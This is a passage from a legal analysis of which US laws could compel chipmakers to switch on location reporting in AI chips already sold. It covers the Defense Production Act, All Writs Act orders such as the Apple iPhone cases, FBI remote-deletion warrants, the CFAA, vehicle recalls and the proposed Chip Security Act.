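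This is the most promising wording in the DPA for features that restrict chips. If the President may forbid a data centre to use certain chips for civilian work, he can presumably require something milder, such as a cap on their speed. But an owner could obey by changing its own settings or switching the machines off, so the order would not obviously require the maker to build a restricting feature.

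The President might instead rely on the word "conditions" to create a domestic version of the export licence, by ordering makers to supply new chips only to American customers who had turned on location reporting in the chips they already owned. A growing cloud company would probably comply, for the same reasons as its Malaysian counterpart.

Under Title I, the government may not control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the President finds that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met in any other way without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition on Title I generally, but under the statute they apply only to control of the civilian market. A single rated order therefore does not need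 them, though a rule on who may buy AI chips in the United States plainly would.

The first finding is plausible for AI chips, which have been in short supply for years. The second is hard to make honestly because it is about whether the military can get enough chips. A President worried about smuggling would want to know where other chips are even if the Pentagon had all it needed.

The government has used allocation to control exports before. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency relied on the DPA to require its approval for exports of certain masks and gloves. American hospitals were running out of them, so limiting exports helped meet domestic need. If the Pentagon were short of AI chips, it could make a similar case for keeping track of the ones in the country.

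Congress may soon narrow these powers. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would renew the DPA until September 2031 but allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill's published text would also limit the President's control of the civilian market to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). An amendment proposed in June would have added much the same text to the defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026).

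The emergency requirement would be no harder to meet than IEEPA's. The time limit could matter more, because AI chips stay in service for several years and an allocation rule that required owners to report would lapse after about 18 months.

### Asking owners where their chips are

Section 705 of the DPA lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer or enforce the Act. He can require reports, have companies keep records, and inspect their premises and property. The power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and BIS regularly sends companies compulsory surveys under it.

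President Biden used section 705 for AI in October 2023. His Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, which corresponds to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format.

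Critics objected that a law about industrial production did not authorise continuing supervision of a technology. The government replied that it could not plan to use AI for defence without knowing what industry was building and how reliable it was. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalised the rule. No court had ruled on the dispute when Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

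The revocation ended the reporting programme but left section 705 unchanged. A President could at any time issue a new demand with a lower threshold and ask American data centres how many AI chips they have and at which addresses. This is the strongest power the DPA offers for the 60,000 chips, and using it requires no firmware, signature or restart.

It also weakens the case for an activation order. The government can use Section 705 only for information it cannot get adequately from another official or responsible source, and only as far as necessary or appropriate. If owners answer a questionnaire truthfully, the government learns as much about chips in the United States as it would from timed pings, and lying on the form is a crime. Location reporting adds information only where officials have reason to distrust the answers, and in those cases they can send an inspector.

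Government lawyers could still try to stretch the section's inspection and record-keeping powers to cover location reporting, as they could with the similar powers in ECRA and IEEPA. The argument is again much stronger for a feature that already works than for one a company would have to develop.

Officials may not publish information that a company submits in confidence unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defence. A demand for information made while the Act has lapsed would be open to challenge. By its terms, section 705 lasts two years beyond the Act, but Congress did not include it among the provisions exempted from expiry.

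### Customers who sue the maker

Like IEEPA, the DPA protects companies that comply. Under Section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a DPA rule or order. The protection holds even if a court later strikes the order down.

The leading case shows how generously courts can read the DPA. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because the government had asked the company's suppliers, often informally, to put military work first. Eastern won a large judgment, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 1976, holding that the DPA could excuse delays caused by informal government pressure as well as by formal orders.

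A chipmaker should not rely too heavily on that decision. Eastern complained about delay, which a priority system inevitably causes. An owner whose chips had been deliberately slowed would be objecting to the order's purpose, and the maker would need to show that the order required it to slow them. If the government had only paid the maker to write firmware, installing it on customers' machines might count as the maker's own choice. Section 707 is a defence against claims and gives the maker no right to alter a machine that its customer refuses to update.

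Section 707 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives companies immunity from liability for complying with orders under the Act, but it does not reimburse their losses. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996). Chemical companies had made Agent Orange, a defoliant used in Vietnam, under rated orders and settled with veterans who said it had made them ill. Two of the companies then asked the government to cover the cost, and the Court held that section 707 did not require it to. A chipmaker that lost customers because of an activation order, or settled with them to keep their business, would likewise bear the loss unless its contract with the government said otherwise. The chipmaker would be wise to negotiate such a clause before accepting the order. It would have some room to do so because section 104 forbids the President to use the DPA to impose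 price controls.

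## Court orders, warrants and recall laws that change products after sale

Congress wrote export control law, IEEPA and the DPA to govern trade and supply, so an activation order fits their wording poorly. Changing a product people already own is fairly ordinary elsewhere in US law. Judges have ordered Apple to help unlock its customers' phones, the FBI has deleted files from thousands of private computers, and carmakers routinely alter cars they sold years ago. But these powers come with conditions that AI chips mostly don't meet.

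### The All Writs Act

The All Writs Act, first passed in 1789, lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", as long as the writs fit the usages and principles of law. A writ is a written command from a court. The Act doesn't expand the kinds of cases courts can hear, but a judge who has issued a search warrant can use it to make a third party help carry out the search.

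The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977) is the main authority on how much help a court can demand. The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business and had a court's permission to attach pen registers, which record the numbers dialled, to two telephone lines. The telephone company identified the right wires but refused to lease the spare lines that the FBI needed to install the devices out of the gamblers' sight. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a judge could order the company to help.

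Lower courts have drawn a three-part test from the decision: how close the company is to the matter under investigation, how heavy a burden the order imposes, and whether the government needs the company's help. The telephone company had a weak case on all three. Suspects were using its lines, and it was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. It already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud, and the FBI was to pay the company at prevailing rates. Agents had spent four days looking for somewhere else to attach the devices.

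The best-known attempt to go further followed a December 2015 attack that killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone that one of the attackers had used, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the Justice Department's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* on 16 February 2016, the day prosecutors requested it. The order required Apple to disable the erasing function, remove the software delays between guesses and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. The phone would run only software that Apple had signed, so the FBI needed Apple's help, just as BIS would need a chipmaker's.

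Pym's order was narrow. It called for software coded with the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. The software would load into temporary memory and leave the operating system unaltered. Apple had to tell the government the reasonable cost of the work, and had five business days to object that complying would be too burdensome.

Thirteen days later, a magistrate judge in New York refused a milder request. Orenstein (2016), *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist in the Execution*, concerned an iPhone that agents had seized from Jun Feng, who later pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy. The phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could have opened it with little work. Apple had helped with such requests at least 70 times before.

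Orenstein held that the Act does not let courts give the government a power that Congress has considered and declined to grant. He added that the request would also fail the three-part test. The government argued that Apple was closely connected to the crime because Feng owned the phone but only licensed its software from Apple. Orenstein replied that the software had played no meaningful part in Feng's drug dealing. In weighing the burden on Apple, he counted the damage to its reputation and the dozen similar cases then pending, as well as the hours needed to unlock this phone. He also doubted that the government needed Apple's help, because it had told another court that it had technology for unlocking some iPhones.

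No appeals court ruled on either case. The FBI got into the California phone without Apple's help, and Pym cancelled her order on 29 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone Seized During the Execution*. In New York, the government asked a district judge to reverse Orenstein, but someone supplied the passcode and the judge denied the request as moot on 25 April, according to the Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist in the Execution*. Rulings by magistrate judges do not bind other courts, so the 1977 decision remains the main authority. Zottola (2021) argues in *All Powerful?* that the FBI's request to Apple failed the test from that decision.

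### From one phone to a fleet of chips

A court could adapt the California order to a smuggling case. Suppose prosecutors have charged a ring with diverting 500 AI chips, know which chips they are, and have a warrant to find them. A judge could order the maker to produce location firmware that works only on those 500, using each chip's identity key the way the California order used the iPhone's identifier.

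Nvidia would have trouble arguing that this is a heavy burden, because it already distributes its Fleet Intelligence software, much as the telephone company already used pen registers. A chipmaker without such software would have a stronger argument, because it would have to develop some, while the telephone company could lease a spare line without developing anything. Either chipmaker could also argue that it no longer owns the chips and had no part in the crime.

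But the FBI had the iPhone and could load Apple's software itself. It can't do that with a chip it is trying to locate, because it doesn't have the chip.

The limits that made Pym's order defensible would also prevent a court from extending it to a whole fleet. An order under the Act has to assist a case or warrant already before the court, and no single investigation covers all 100,000 chips in the test case. Nobody suspects the American firms or the Malaysian cloud company of anything. Prosecutors could apply repeatedly for small batches, but each application would strengthen the maker's claim that the burden is growing. Orenstein's main objection would also apply. He thought the government was treating the Act as general legislation, which it could cite in case after case without asking Congress.

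The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, makes Orenstein's reasoning a bigger problem for the government. If Congress debated the bill and rejected it, a judge who agreed with him would refuse to grant the same power by court order. The U.S. Supreme Court took a less strict approach in 1977, soon after Congress had told courts to make telephone companies help with wiretaps. The majority declined to infer that courts had lacked such a power before. By that reasoning, passing a chip bill would not prove that judges had no authority before it passed.

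The law professors Robert Chesney and Steve Vladeck proposed a different limit, which Durusau quotes on his blog. Under their proposal, courts could make a company help the government exploit existing weaknesses in its software, but not create "material new software vulnerabilities". A court applying this limit could probably order a chip maker to use a finished location tool, but would be more reluctant to order it to build a new remote off-switch, which hackers might learn to operate.

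Congress passed a separate law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), to require telephone carriers to make their networks capable of court-approved wiretaps. CALEA covers equipment already in service and divides the work much as an activation order would have to. Carriers must have the capability, and manufacturers must supply them with the necessary modifications in reasonable time and at a reasonable charge. For equipment installed by the start of 1995, the government could pay for the changes. If it didn't agree to a carrier's request for payment, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Congress also barred law enforcement agencies from using CALEA to require any specific design.

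### Changing private computers under a warrant

The FBI sometimes changes other people's computers itself. In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state broke into organisations' Exchange email servers and left "web shells", small scripts that let them return. Many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds of American servers still had them at the end of March. The Justice Department (2021) announced in April that the FBI had copied one early hacking group's remaining scripts and deleted them by sending each server a command through the script itself. The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in.

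A larger operation targeted PlugX, malicious software that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to steal files. French police had gained access to the server that controlled one version, and that version included a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command and sent it to infected machines in the United States under nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. The Justice Department said the operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.

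Both operations relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A warrant normally covers property in the judge's own district, but this provision lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers in five or more districts if they are "protected computers that have been damaged without authorization". The damage must be part of a suspected violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. In the Exchange case, the warrant published with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) allowed agents to delete the web shells but prohibited any other change to how the servers worked.

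Later operations have gone beyond deleting files. The FBI proposed blocking some connections on the hacked home and office routers that made up the KV Botnet, so that the hackers could not return. In its affidavit, published by the Justice Department, the FBI argued that courts may authorise the seizure of an innocent person's property when criminals are using it. In January 2024 the FBI changed the firewall rules on another set of routers and temporarily collected routing information from them, according to the Justice Department. Collecting that information is the closest any of these operations came to switching on a reporting feature. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had reset internet settings on routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in more than 23 states.

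The FBI kept these changes limited. A restart would undo the blocks on the KV Botnet routers, and owners could reverse the 2026 changes with a factory reset. In the KV Botnet case, the FBI told the court that it did not want to install software, although the committee that drafted the rule had expected investigators to do so. Location firmware would be a more lasting change and would be of little use if the owner could easily remove it.

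The rule also fits smuggled chips badly. Nobody has hacked them, and they work as designed. Smuggling them violates ECRA, but an ECRA violation is not enough for a warrant based on computer damage. Rule 41 separately allows remote searches for any crime when someone has used technology to conceal which district a computer is in. A smuggler who disguised a data centre's internet address might meet that condition. The warrant would authorise investigators to search, but they would still need the maker's signature to add firmware.

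These warrants are of little use for the 10,000 chips in China. In the PlugX case, the Justice Department promised in its *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* to send the delete command only to machines in the United States. The French-led operation covered computers in ten other countries under a separate legal framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. For the 60,000 American chips, the problem is that there is no crime to investigate.

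### Whether a chipmaker would be hacking its customers

The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, so a secret location feature could violate the act. The act also makes it a crime to transmit code that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment to the availability of a system, so an update that slowed or disabled a chip could violate this ban. Both bans can cover computers abroad if their use affects American commerce.

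The owner's consent usually gives the maker authorisation, for example when the maker explains that an update reports the chip's location and the owner installs it. Consent is less certain when the maker hides the feature in a security release, as Apple found after its updates slowed iPhones with ageing batteries. Apple argued that customers had installed the updates voluntarily, but in 2018 a federal judge in California let a CFAA claim proceed because agreeing to an update does not necessarily mean agreeing to the harm it causes. Apple later settled for up to $500 million without admitting wrongdoing. An owner whose chips slowed down after an update could bring a similar claim.

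The Act exempts "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity of a law enforcement agency", with a similar exemption for US intelligence agencies. This plainly covers an FBI agent carrying out a valid warrant. BIS has criminal investigators, so a location check in one of their cases would probably qualify too. A standing rule that every chip must report its location looks more like regulation than an investigation, so the exemption may not cover it.

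The CFAA's exemption does not mention companies acting under government orders. A chipmaker could argue that an investigation is still the agency's when a company does the technical work. Agencies do work this way. The security company CrowdStrike, for example, carried out an operation with the Justice Department and other agencies against Sality, a network of infected computers. But Congress expressly protected companies from lawsuits for helping with court-ordered wiretaps and wrote no such protection into the CFAA. A court could treat the omission as deliberate.

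The exemption also covers only "lawfully authorized" activity. If a court later held that BIS had no power to issue the activation order, the chipmaker could lose its defence after it had sent out the update. Prosecutors are very unlikely to charge a company for obeying the government, but customers can sue under the CFAA if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, which a short outage at a data centre could easily cost. ECRA has no obvious equivalent of the protection that IEEPA and the DPA give companies that comply, so a chipmaker facing an order under clause (7) would be wise to insist on its customers' consent or a court order.

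### Recalls

American law goes furthest in requiring changes to sold products when those products are cars. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must notify owners and fix it. If the manufacturer does not act, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall. Before doing so, the agency must publish an initial decision, let the company respond, and then find that the vehicles violate a safety standard or have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk of accidents, injury or death.

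The manufacturer must repair the car without charge, replace it or refund the price less depreciation, and the right to a free remedy lasts 15 years from the first sale. If the manufacturer refuses, the government has to sue. A federal appeals court held in 1975 that the judge must then decide afresh whether a defect exists. The court also said the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without identifying the engineering cause.

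Carmakers now carry out many recalls by remote software update. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because their driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It sent the cars an update that added warnings and checks. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall. In an earlier recall of about 54,000 cars, Tesla removed a function that let them roll slowly through stop signs. That update restricted what customers could do with a product they had bought, and the recall law plainly supported it.

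Makers have disabled recalled products. In 2016, Samsung and the Consumer Product Safety Commission recalled the Galaxy Note 7 phone because its batteries could catch fire. Owners had returned more than 93% of the American phones by December, when Samsung announced an update that would stop the rest from charging. Verizon, a mobile network, at first refused to distribute the update because some customers might have no other phone in an emergency. Samsung had offered refunds and exchanges, which made the update much easier to justify than an uncompensated kill switch.

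None of this lets the government recall AI chips for lacking location reporting. The safety commission regulates consumer products, not data-centre chips. NHTSA could deal with a faulty AI chip inside a car, but not a working chip in a Chinese data centre, which poses no danger on the road. More generally, recall laws deal with dangers in the product, and a chip made without location reporting still does everything its buyer paid for. BIS is worried about who has the chip and what they do with it.

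### The wartime communications power

Section 606 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 606) lets the President close radio stations or put them under government control in war or another proclaimed emergency. He has a similar power over wire communications, but only during a war or threat of war. A data centre's network connections might count as wire communication facilities, so he could perhaps cut them off or have an agency run them.

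A GPU is not a communications facility in the ordinary sense, and section 606 does not mention makers or software. The section would let the President take over equipment, but would not clearly let him order a company to write firmware for it. The government must also pay the owner just compensation. An owner who thinks the offer is too low can take 75% of it and sue for more.

### What export law lacks

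ECRA has no trigger as specific as a safety defect or a hacked computer. If clause (7) covers activation orders at all, BIS could order location reporting as soon as it decided this would help companies comply. A chip law modelled on recalls might require BIS to find that a significant number of chips of a particular model had been diverted. Makers could then contest the evidence, and owners of other models would know the order did not apply to them.

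Recall law also expressly imposes a duty on the maker that continues after the sale. A similar duty for chipmakers would settle most of the argument over whether BIS can demand new firmware. Recall law does less to ensure that owners install the fix. Car owners generally have no federal duty to accept a repair, and many never do, even though it is free and protects them. Chip owners would have less reason to accept a feature that mainly helps the government. Congress has partly addressed this problem for cars by forbidding larger rental companies to rent out recalled vehicles until they are repaired. A similar rule could forbid cloud companies to rent out chips that lack the location update, and it would cover the many American data centres that ECRA barely regulates.

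ECRA offers no remedy comparable to a free repair or a refund for an owner who loses computing time to an activation order. The firmware would probably be free, but a faulty update could disable a whole cluster. CALEA's treatment of old equipment suggests a compromise, in which the government either pays for the change or waits for owners to replace their chips. Waiting would be less of a drawback for the government than it was with telephone exchanges, because owners replace AI chips much sooner.

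Courts also have a larger role under these other laws than under ECRA. A judge has to approve a warrant or an All Writs Act order before anyone acts on it, and a carmaker that resists a recall gets a fresh hearing on the facts. A chipmaker fighting an ECRA order would have little more than the narrow *ultra vires* claim, usually after the order had taken effect. Its lawyers could cite CALEA and the recall laws to support that claim. When Congress has wanted makers to alter equipment already in use, it has said so expressly and specified who pays, and clause (7) does neither.

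## What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act would write timed pings to a landmark server into statute as one way of showing that a chip has not been diverted, so BIS would no longer have to argue that ECRA's "measures for compliance" covers them. But the Act's main duty applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad. It deals much less directly with a chip that stays in the same data centre.

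### Where the bill stands

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Act as S. 1705 in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, on 15 May. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026.

Supporters have tried to attach the Act to the NDAA, which Congress passes every year. Huizenga prepared an amendment for the 2026 NDAA, but the bill became law without it. He prepared another in June 2026 for the 2027 bill. The House passed its version of that bill 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. The votes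 are therefore weak evidence of how much support chip tracking has.

By July the Chip Security Act was one of three export control bills that lawmakers wanted in the NDAA. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. China objected to all three bills, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

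Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and needed only Scott's approval.

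House Republicans published the negotiated NDAA on 8 December. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes two of the bill's chip provisions. One caps shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume supplied to customers in the United States, much like the cap BIS adopted in January. The other requires the Commerce Department to refuse licences to export the most advanced chips to companies from countries of concern. The report does not mention the Chip Security Act. The leaders' agreement makes it likely that the NDAA includes some version of the Act, but does not confirm its inclusion or wording. Both chambers must still pass the NDAA, and the President must sign it.

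Huizenga (2026) proposed the most detailed recent version of the Act on 28 June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Quotations from the Act below come from that amendment unless attributed to another version, and Congress may enact different wording.

### How the wording changed

The Act began as a requirement for location checks and became a broader requirement to detect diversion.

| Version | What a chip would need | When the duty applies | Deadline |
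|---|---|---|---|
| Original bills, May 2025 | A mechanism for location verification | Before export, reexport or in-country transfer | 180 days |
| House redraft, August 2025 | A mechanism that "permits location verification" | "Before" any of those events | One year |
| Committee text, March 2026 | A mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" | When a chip "is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" | One year |
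| Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | The same, but "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" Commerce gives Congress | The same | One year |

The August text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required chips to be capable of location verification before export. Under the two 2026 texts, a chip could have no location feature if Commerce had another reliable way to tell whether it had been smuggled.

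The last change gives Commerce still more control. The March version required Commerce's rule to go as far as was practicable, but under the June version the rule needs to go only as far as Commerce's own recommendations. If Commerce told Congress that regular inspections were enough, the Act would not require Commerce to mandate location firmware.

The change in wording on timing may matter more for chips already sold. The 2025 texts required a chip to pass a check "before" a transaction. The 2026 texts drop that word, which leaves some room to argue that the duty continues after the chip arrives.

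### What Commerce would have to do

The Act would first have Commerce conduct a study to identify possible chip security mechanisms, estimate their costs and recommend a set that is technically feasible and would detect smuggling. Commerce would have to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, as well as chipmakers, security experts and the public.

If the President signed the Act on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by 29 July 2027, propose a rule by 27 September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. The report could also recommend looser export controls for chips that have the mechanisms. Looser controls would give foreign buyers a reason to accept location reporting, because a country might get more chips if its data centre operators could prove where their chips were.

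The rule could vary by region and by company. Commerce could demand timed pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia and accept a yearly inspection from a large American operator in Ireland. The department would also have to propose how the rule could work in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws.

The final rule "may" include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it lawfully should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding to location checks would then have to be reported. A smuggled chip will probably stop responding well before anyone finds evidence of where it went, so a duty to report only known diversions would miss many cases. The duty would also cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a chip's location.

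Commerce would have to assess by the end of 2028, and again in each of the following three years, whether the mechanisms needed improvement. It could require better mechanisms within two years of completing an assessment, so the last new requirement could come as late as 2033. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the committee version allows far too much time. Rehman also points out that the deadlines are maximums. Commerce could move faster, though the consultations would make it hard to move much faster.

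Breaking a rule or order under the Act would count as a violation of ECRA, with the same fines, prison terms and loss of export privileges.

### Which mechanisms would count

The Act covers data-centre AI chips and the computers that contain them. It leaves out gaming chips, ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the June text gives three examples:

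- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed pings through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.

Commerce could also accept any other method that showed "with significant confidence" that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. Only the pings would involve activating a dormant feature, so the Act could take full effect without any activation orders if Commerce decided that inspectors and signed statements were good enough.

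Inspections and signed statements would be a weak way to catch a determined smuggler. Rehman notes that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. Signed statements depend on the signer's honesty, although the Act tries to limit them to American operators that keep continuous control of their chips from installation to disposal. A cloud company with no American parent would have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable, but the conditions attached to this option mention only US-headquartered companies, which makes the drafting awkward.

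The definition of diversion makes timed pings easier to use. A mechanism only has to detect whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another that Commerce names. Pings may be too imprecise to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, but neither is ordinarily a destination of concern. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out China, because even the island of Hainan is more than 1,800 kilometres from Singapore.

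### Chips sold before the rule

The Chip Security Act would give Commerce a year to require a chip security mechanism for every AI chip that "is exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred". Whether the requirement reaches chips already abroad depends largely on whether "is" covers past exports or only future transactions.

A chipmaker would read the provision's present tense as covering only transactions made after the rule takes effect. A chip sent to Malaysia in 2025 "was" exported, so the provision would not reach it. Elsewhere in the same section, the drafters wrote "has been exported" when they meant chips already abroad, so they knew how to include such chips. The Dictionary Act, a general federal statute on interpretation, provides that the present tense normally includes the future as well as the present, but it has no such provision for the past. Courts also presume that laws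 do not attach new duties to completed transactions.

Government lawyers could answer that "is exported" describes which chips the duty covers, not when it applies. They would point out that the drafters removed the word "before". The same amendment lets Commerce require enhanced mechanisms "at the time the product is exported", which suggests that the main duty has no such limit. The Act's purpose also supports this reading, because smugglers mostly divert chips after delivery, and a mechanism that only had to exist at the border would be nearly useless.

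The purpose argument shows that a chip exported under the new rule must stay secured afterwards, so its owner could not switch off location reporting the day after delivery. The government would also need to show that a chip exported two years earlier, and not moved since, must acquire the feature, and the argument does not establish that. The removal of "before" is consistent with the chipmaker's narrower reading, since Congress could have wanted the duty to continue for new exports without extending it to old ones. That reading is better, though the drafting is loose enough for Commerce to try the broader one.

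Older chips would come under the rule if their owner reexported or transferred them. If the Malaysian company shipped its chips to Thailand or sold them to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, the chips would then need a mechanism. Converting a commercial data centre to military work might have the same effect, because a change of end use also counts as an in-country transfer. Sending a faulty chip to Taiwan for repair might also trigger the rule, because the chip would cross a border on the way out and again on the way back.

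The rule would thus reach older chips gradually, as owners resold or repaired them. Most resales come late in a chip's life, when newer models outperform it. An owner that bought its chips in 2026 and ran them until they wore out might never have to do anything to comply.

If a chip were resold, it would also be unclear who had to supply the firmware. The Act requires the chip "to be secured" but does not specify who must secure it, and it requires Commerce to ask the public to help clarify who is subject to the requirement. A rule of construction excludes companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, but not companies that design them, so the drafters evidently expected the duty to fall on firms like Nvidia.

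If Commerce accepted only timed pings for a model that Nvidia still exported, Nvidia would have to finish and sign the firmware to keep selling that model abroad, and owners of older units of that model could use the same firmware. The owner of a discontinued model could not lawfully resell it abroad without a mechanism, but Nvidia would lose no new sales by refusing to develop one. Commerce might order Nvidia to support the old model, but Nvidia could reply that it was not a party to the resale. Allowing an audit instead would avoid the dispute.

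### Whether "verify" includes ordering activation

The Act refers most clearly to chips already abroad in a paragraph on enforcement. It lets the Secretary "verify" who owns a chip and where it is, "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", if the chip "has been exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". On an ordinary reading, this covers chips exported before the Act passed, even if they do not move again.

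The power allows a wide range of methods. BIS could send an inspector, compare serial numbers with sales records or hire a contractor to run landmark servers. If an owner had already switched on location reporting, BIS could ping the chip without waiting for a licence application or evidence of a crime. The Act lists timed pings as an example of a security mechanism, so a chipmaker would have little basis for objecting that they are an improper way to verify location.

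An activation order would need more than the power to verify, which lets the Secretary act but imposes no duty on anyone else. The second power after it lets the Secretary "require any person involved in the design, manufacture, sale" and several other stages of a chip's life to provide information. The drafters wrote "require" when they wanted to make private companies do something, and they left it out of the power to verify. A court would probably infer that "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate" lets the Secretary choose between methods available to the department, but not compel a chipmaker's engineers to help.

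The government's best answer is that verification often requires the owner's help. An inspector needs access to the building, and a landmark server needs a response from the chip. A power to verify would be of little use if owners could defeat it by turning off a setting. This argument is fairly persuasive when the maker has finished the software and the owner only has to enable it. It is much less persuasive when nobody has written the firmware, because Commerce could still verify the location by other means, such as an inspection.

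The paragraph also gives the Secretary these powers "in carrying out this subsection", which is about mechanisms for chips that companies export. An owner could argue that Commerce may therefore verify only chips that the mechanism rule covers. But the paragraph refers to chips that have been exported, without requiring that they were exported after a certain date, so that argument would give some of its wording little effect.

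BIS would do better to combine the new power with its existing ones. It could cite clause (7) of section 4813 as authority for an order to leave working location software on, and cite the Chip Security Act as evidence that Congress considers location checks a normal part of export control. Chipmakers can now object that ECRA never mentions location, but the Act would show that Congress had considered it.

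### Building a register

Commerce could also keep a record of "the location and current end-user" of each AI chip. Avellar and Grunewald recommended this kind of central registry. It would be useful even without any firmware, because BIS could compare it with inspectors' findings and trace a chip found in the wrong country to its last known holder.

To fill the register, Commerce could demand information from almost everyone who handles a chip, from the designer to the company guarding the building. It could ask for "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms", which presumably covers the results of location checks. However, the power applies to people involved with a chip "being exported, re-exported, or in-country-transferred", which fits new shipments better than chips that arrived years ago. For those older chips, BIS could still use clause (8) of ECRA, as it can today.

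A demand for information would not normally be an activation order, because a company can supply only what it has or can find out. The Malaysian company could answer by counting its chips and sending a list of serial numbers. Commerce would then have to decide whether to trust the list. The Act extends ECRA's confidentiality rules to the information Commerce collects, so Commerce could not ordinarily publish the locations of a customer's data centres.

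### Not directing and forbidding

Nvidia and other critics of chip tracking have worried that location reporting would lead to kill switches. The June text tries to address this concern by providing that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or mechanisms that meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. The same clause covers mandating location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, and applying the Act's requirements to chips in the United States.

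These words mean the Secretary does not have to do such things, but they do not clearly bar the Secretary from doing them if another law allows it. Congress could have written that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch, or that nothing in the Act authorises one. CALEA uses the second kind of wording for the design of telephone equipment.

The distinction could matter most for the enhanced mechanisms. The Act says Commerce "may" require them, so requiring one would be Commerce's choice, and a rule about what the Act directs would not apply. The periodic assessments the Act requires must also examine methods for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and how each method would affect performance. A feature that prevents unauthorised use is close to a restricting feature. Commerce could argue that Congress had told it to study such features, given it discretion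 to adopt them, and said only that it did not have to adopt them.

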